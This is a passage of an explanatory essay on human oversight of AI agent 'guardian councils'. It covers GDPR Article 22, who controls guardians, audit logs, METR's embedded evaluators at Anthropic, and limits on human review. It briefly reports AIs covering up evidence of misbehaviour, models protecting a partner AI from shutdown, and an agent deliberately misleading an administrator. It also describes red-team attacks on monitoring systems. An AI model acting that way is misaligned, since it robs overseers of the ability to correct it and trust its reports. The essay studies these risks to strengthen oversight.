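| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Starts 2 August 2028 |
| Confirmation by two people (AI Act, Article 14) | Remote biometric identification | Starts 2 December 2027 |
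| Human intervention (GDPR, Article 22) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force |

An agent that tidies a server probably isn't high-risk, so the company with the full disk may never have a duty under Article 14. But Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to a bank. Suppose the bank's agent refuses a loan and three guardians approve the refusal. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. By that definition, the refusal is still fully automated, even though four AI systems agreed on it.

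Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, still allows the bank to make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Human intervention can therefore come after the refusal, which falls short of the strictest view.

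That person needs the authority and capability to change the decision, though, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds, according to PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a set of data protection guidelines. An employee who sees only a vote of three to nil can't assess that data. Article 22 may also still apply to the bank even if a clerk makes the final decision. In the SCHUFA cases, which *The red flag for AI?* cites, the EU's highest court held that a preparatory step can itself be the automated decision. The step in those cases was a credit score on which lenders relied heavily, and a council's verdict that clerks nearly always follow looks much the same.

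The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the amendment that would have weakened Article 22. In August 2026, the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* described the reform as still under negotiation, with the existing rules fully in force until it is finished.

### The powers someone has to hold

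Neither article says who may rewrite a council's rules or dismiss a member. The companies that make Claude Code and Codex also supply each agent's guardian and write its standard instructions, although users can lift some blocks. Excluding the developer altogether would be a mistake, because it knows the agent best and can fix faults fastest, but problems start when it holds a power alone.

Whoever writes the council's rules can weaken it without changing any of its members. In the earlier example with independent errors, changing the rule from "one objection blocks" to "all must object" raises the miss rate from 0.49 percent to 42.8 percent. A developer whose customers complain about interruptions has a reason to make that change, and customers would notice only that the agent had become more convenient.

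Choosing who sits on the council is a less noticeable way to do the same thing. In the invented test of guardians A, B and C, C blocked 20 harmless actions that the others allowed. A developer that judged guardians by complaints would replace C first, although the council would then miss ten more of the 200 dangerous actions. The company that owns the server should therefore have to approve any replacement, after seeing how the old and new guardians did on the same test cases.

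Wrongly overriding a veto can do much more harm than wrongly reversing an approval, though people often treat the two as one power. An administrator who wrongly overrides a veto may lose the payroll file, while wrongly reversing an approval only delays a deletion. The company can therefore safely let many people reverse approvals, including anyone in payroll, but should let few override vetoes and require them to record why. If only the developer can override vetoes, it can release whatever a late product launch needs. The payroll department also has to persuade another company to act before the folder is deleted if only the developer can reverse approvals. Reversal takes time, so the system might move approved deletions to a holding area for 30 days before making them permanent.

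Appeals give a biased picture of the council's mistakes, because users notice every false block and can appeal it, while people harmed by a wrongly approved decision may not know there was a decision. A council that learns only from appeals will therefore become too lenient. O'Flaherty similarly named lack of awareness of remedies among the biggest obstacles for people whose rights a system has violated. A developer that is the only judge of appeals also has a conflict of interest, since each appeal it grants is evidence against its own product. It can settle the loudest complaints one by one without fixing the fault that caused them.

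Shutting down the council while the agent keeps running is dangerous because, under a veto arrangement, every action then goes ahead. The stop control should therefore halt the agent first, which also fits Article 14's requirement for a safe state. A developer with sole control over shutdowns could switch off troublesome guardians to keep its service running, or refuse to halt an agent that earns it money. The server's owner therefore needs a separate switch.

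### Who guards the guardians

People who hold these powers need to know how the council is doing, and they could ask another AI system to review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic similarly gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and included the model's review in one of its risk reports. A model can read far more of this material than a human auditor. But a reader who doubts Anthropic's models are trustworthy has the same reason to doubt the review.

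Another layer of AI can catch the council's mistakes, but that layer would need checking too. If it reads the same records as the guardians, it won't find the payroll file either. Someone also has to choose it, write its instructions and decide which decision stands when it disagrees with the council. If the developer does all that, the second layer doesn't reduce the developer's control. The Etzionis' off-switch doesn't settle who has authority either, since someone must still judge when to use it.

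A person in charge of the council may be no more reliable than the guardians, but employers and courts can hold that person responsible. To do so, they need evidence of what went wrong.

People can get that evidence by reading a random sample of approvals, but the sample must be large when misses are rare. Suppose a council lets through 1.5 dangerous actions in every 10,000, as three independent guardians did under majority rule. A reader who recognized every miss would need to check about 20,000 approvals for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If every miss is among the 5 percent of actions that nobody can undo, reading only those reduces the number to about 1,000. The reader should still check a few of the others, in case that assumption is wrong.

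People can investigate a loss if the logs record what each guardian saw and how it voted. Neither the agent nor the guardians should be able to change the logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in October 2026 that AIs have started to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and that developers should treat the tools that record AIs' actions as critical to security.

Outside auditors can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. These were monitoring systems rather than voting councils, but a council's owner could commission the same kind of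 attack.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The most developed example of outside examiners is METR's arrangement with Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders would examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and shouldn't depend on it financially.

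EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what falls into those categories.

METR published two reports on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

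An examiner inside a company can disagree with it in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In the other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to describe which findings depended on hidden material. That is much better than silent redaction, but readers still have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Redactions needn't be so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),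 a pilot with four developers, stated that, except where noted, redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September that if examiners publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous examiner from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly ones. Ajeya Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but was writing for herself. The November assessment fell short of her standard for transparency, more through Anthropic's choice than METR's.

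Before the plan began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was inadequate because METR had too few staff, was too close socially to the people it examined, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's public disagreement partly rebuts the charge of closeness, but METR has published nothing that answers the point about authority. Anthropic compares the team to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have government backing, while METR can't order Anthropic to change or stop anything. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators.

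A council's owner could write better terms from the start. A developer has a fair reason to hide the exact commands that got past every guardian, since attackers could copy them. The number of such commands would help attackers much less, so the examiners should have an unconditional right to publish it.

### Which decisions people can handle

The six powers are of little use if the administrator receives too many requests to review. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the fuller display took a median of 33 seconds per request. If three independent guardians split on 128 of every 10,000 actions, an administrator working at that pace would need about 70 minutes to review those 128. At 100,000 actions a day, the reviews would take nearly 12 hours a day.

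The company therefore has to choose. Let p be the chance that an action is dangerous once the guardians have voted, s the share of dangerous actions that the person would catch, L the loss if the action goes wrong, and c the cost of the review. Leaving aside safe actions that the person would wrongly refuse, reading a case is better than letting it go ahead when:

L > c / (p × s)

Suppose a review takes five minutes and the person catches 75.8 percent of dangerous actions, as those volunteers did. With the shared blind spot from the earlier example, about 3 percent of split votes concern a dangerous action, so reviewing one is worthwhile if the loss would exceed about three and a half hours of work. Only about one unanimous approval in 5,000 is dangerous, so the loss would have to exceed about 540 hours. An administrator should therefore ignore some split votes over scratch files but read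 a unanimous approval to delete the customer database.

Some cases should go to a person whatever result the formula gives. These include proposals to change the guardians' instructions or logs, because the council would otherwise be ruling on its own oversight. Proposals to shut down another AI should also go to a person, because models in tests often protected a partner from shutdown. Decisions to dismiss an employee should too, because the employee should be able to make their case to someone who can change the outcome.

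Sending the right cases to a person doesn't ensure that the person understands them. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed that an AI should have to ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, benefits and drawbacks rather than just click "OK", so the AI might first have to teach them the background and then quiz them. Schulman thought developers could start on this with current techniques, and that it would already help against phishing, in which an attacker tricks an AI assistant into spending its user's money or giving away passwords.

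On the server, the quiz might ask which scheduled jobs read files in the folder. An administrator who couldn't answer would have to find out before approving the deletion. But if the agent didn't know about payroll either, it would teach the administrator that no job reads the folder and mark that answer correct. An agent could also do this on purpose to hide something. Schulman also has the AI enforce the limit on itself, so the check depends on the system being checked. A council could fix both weaknesses by setting questions from records that the agent doesn't control and withholding the action until the person passes. Schulman presented the idea as preliminary, without experimental evidence.

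He also called it deeply flawed. Companies would want to drop the requirement because it slows them down. He was more worried that regulators would come under pressure to extend it to work that AI should be free to do, much as a union's lobbying has kept conductors on New York's subway trains. Extending it too far would also undermine the safeguard. If teaching and testing take ten minutes per case, an administrator with two hours a day can decide 12 cases properly. With a longer list of "consequential" actions, the administrator would soon be guessing the quiz answers.
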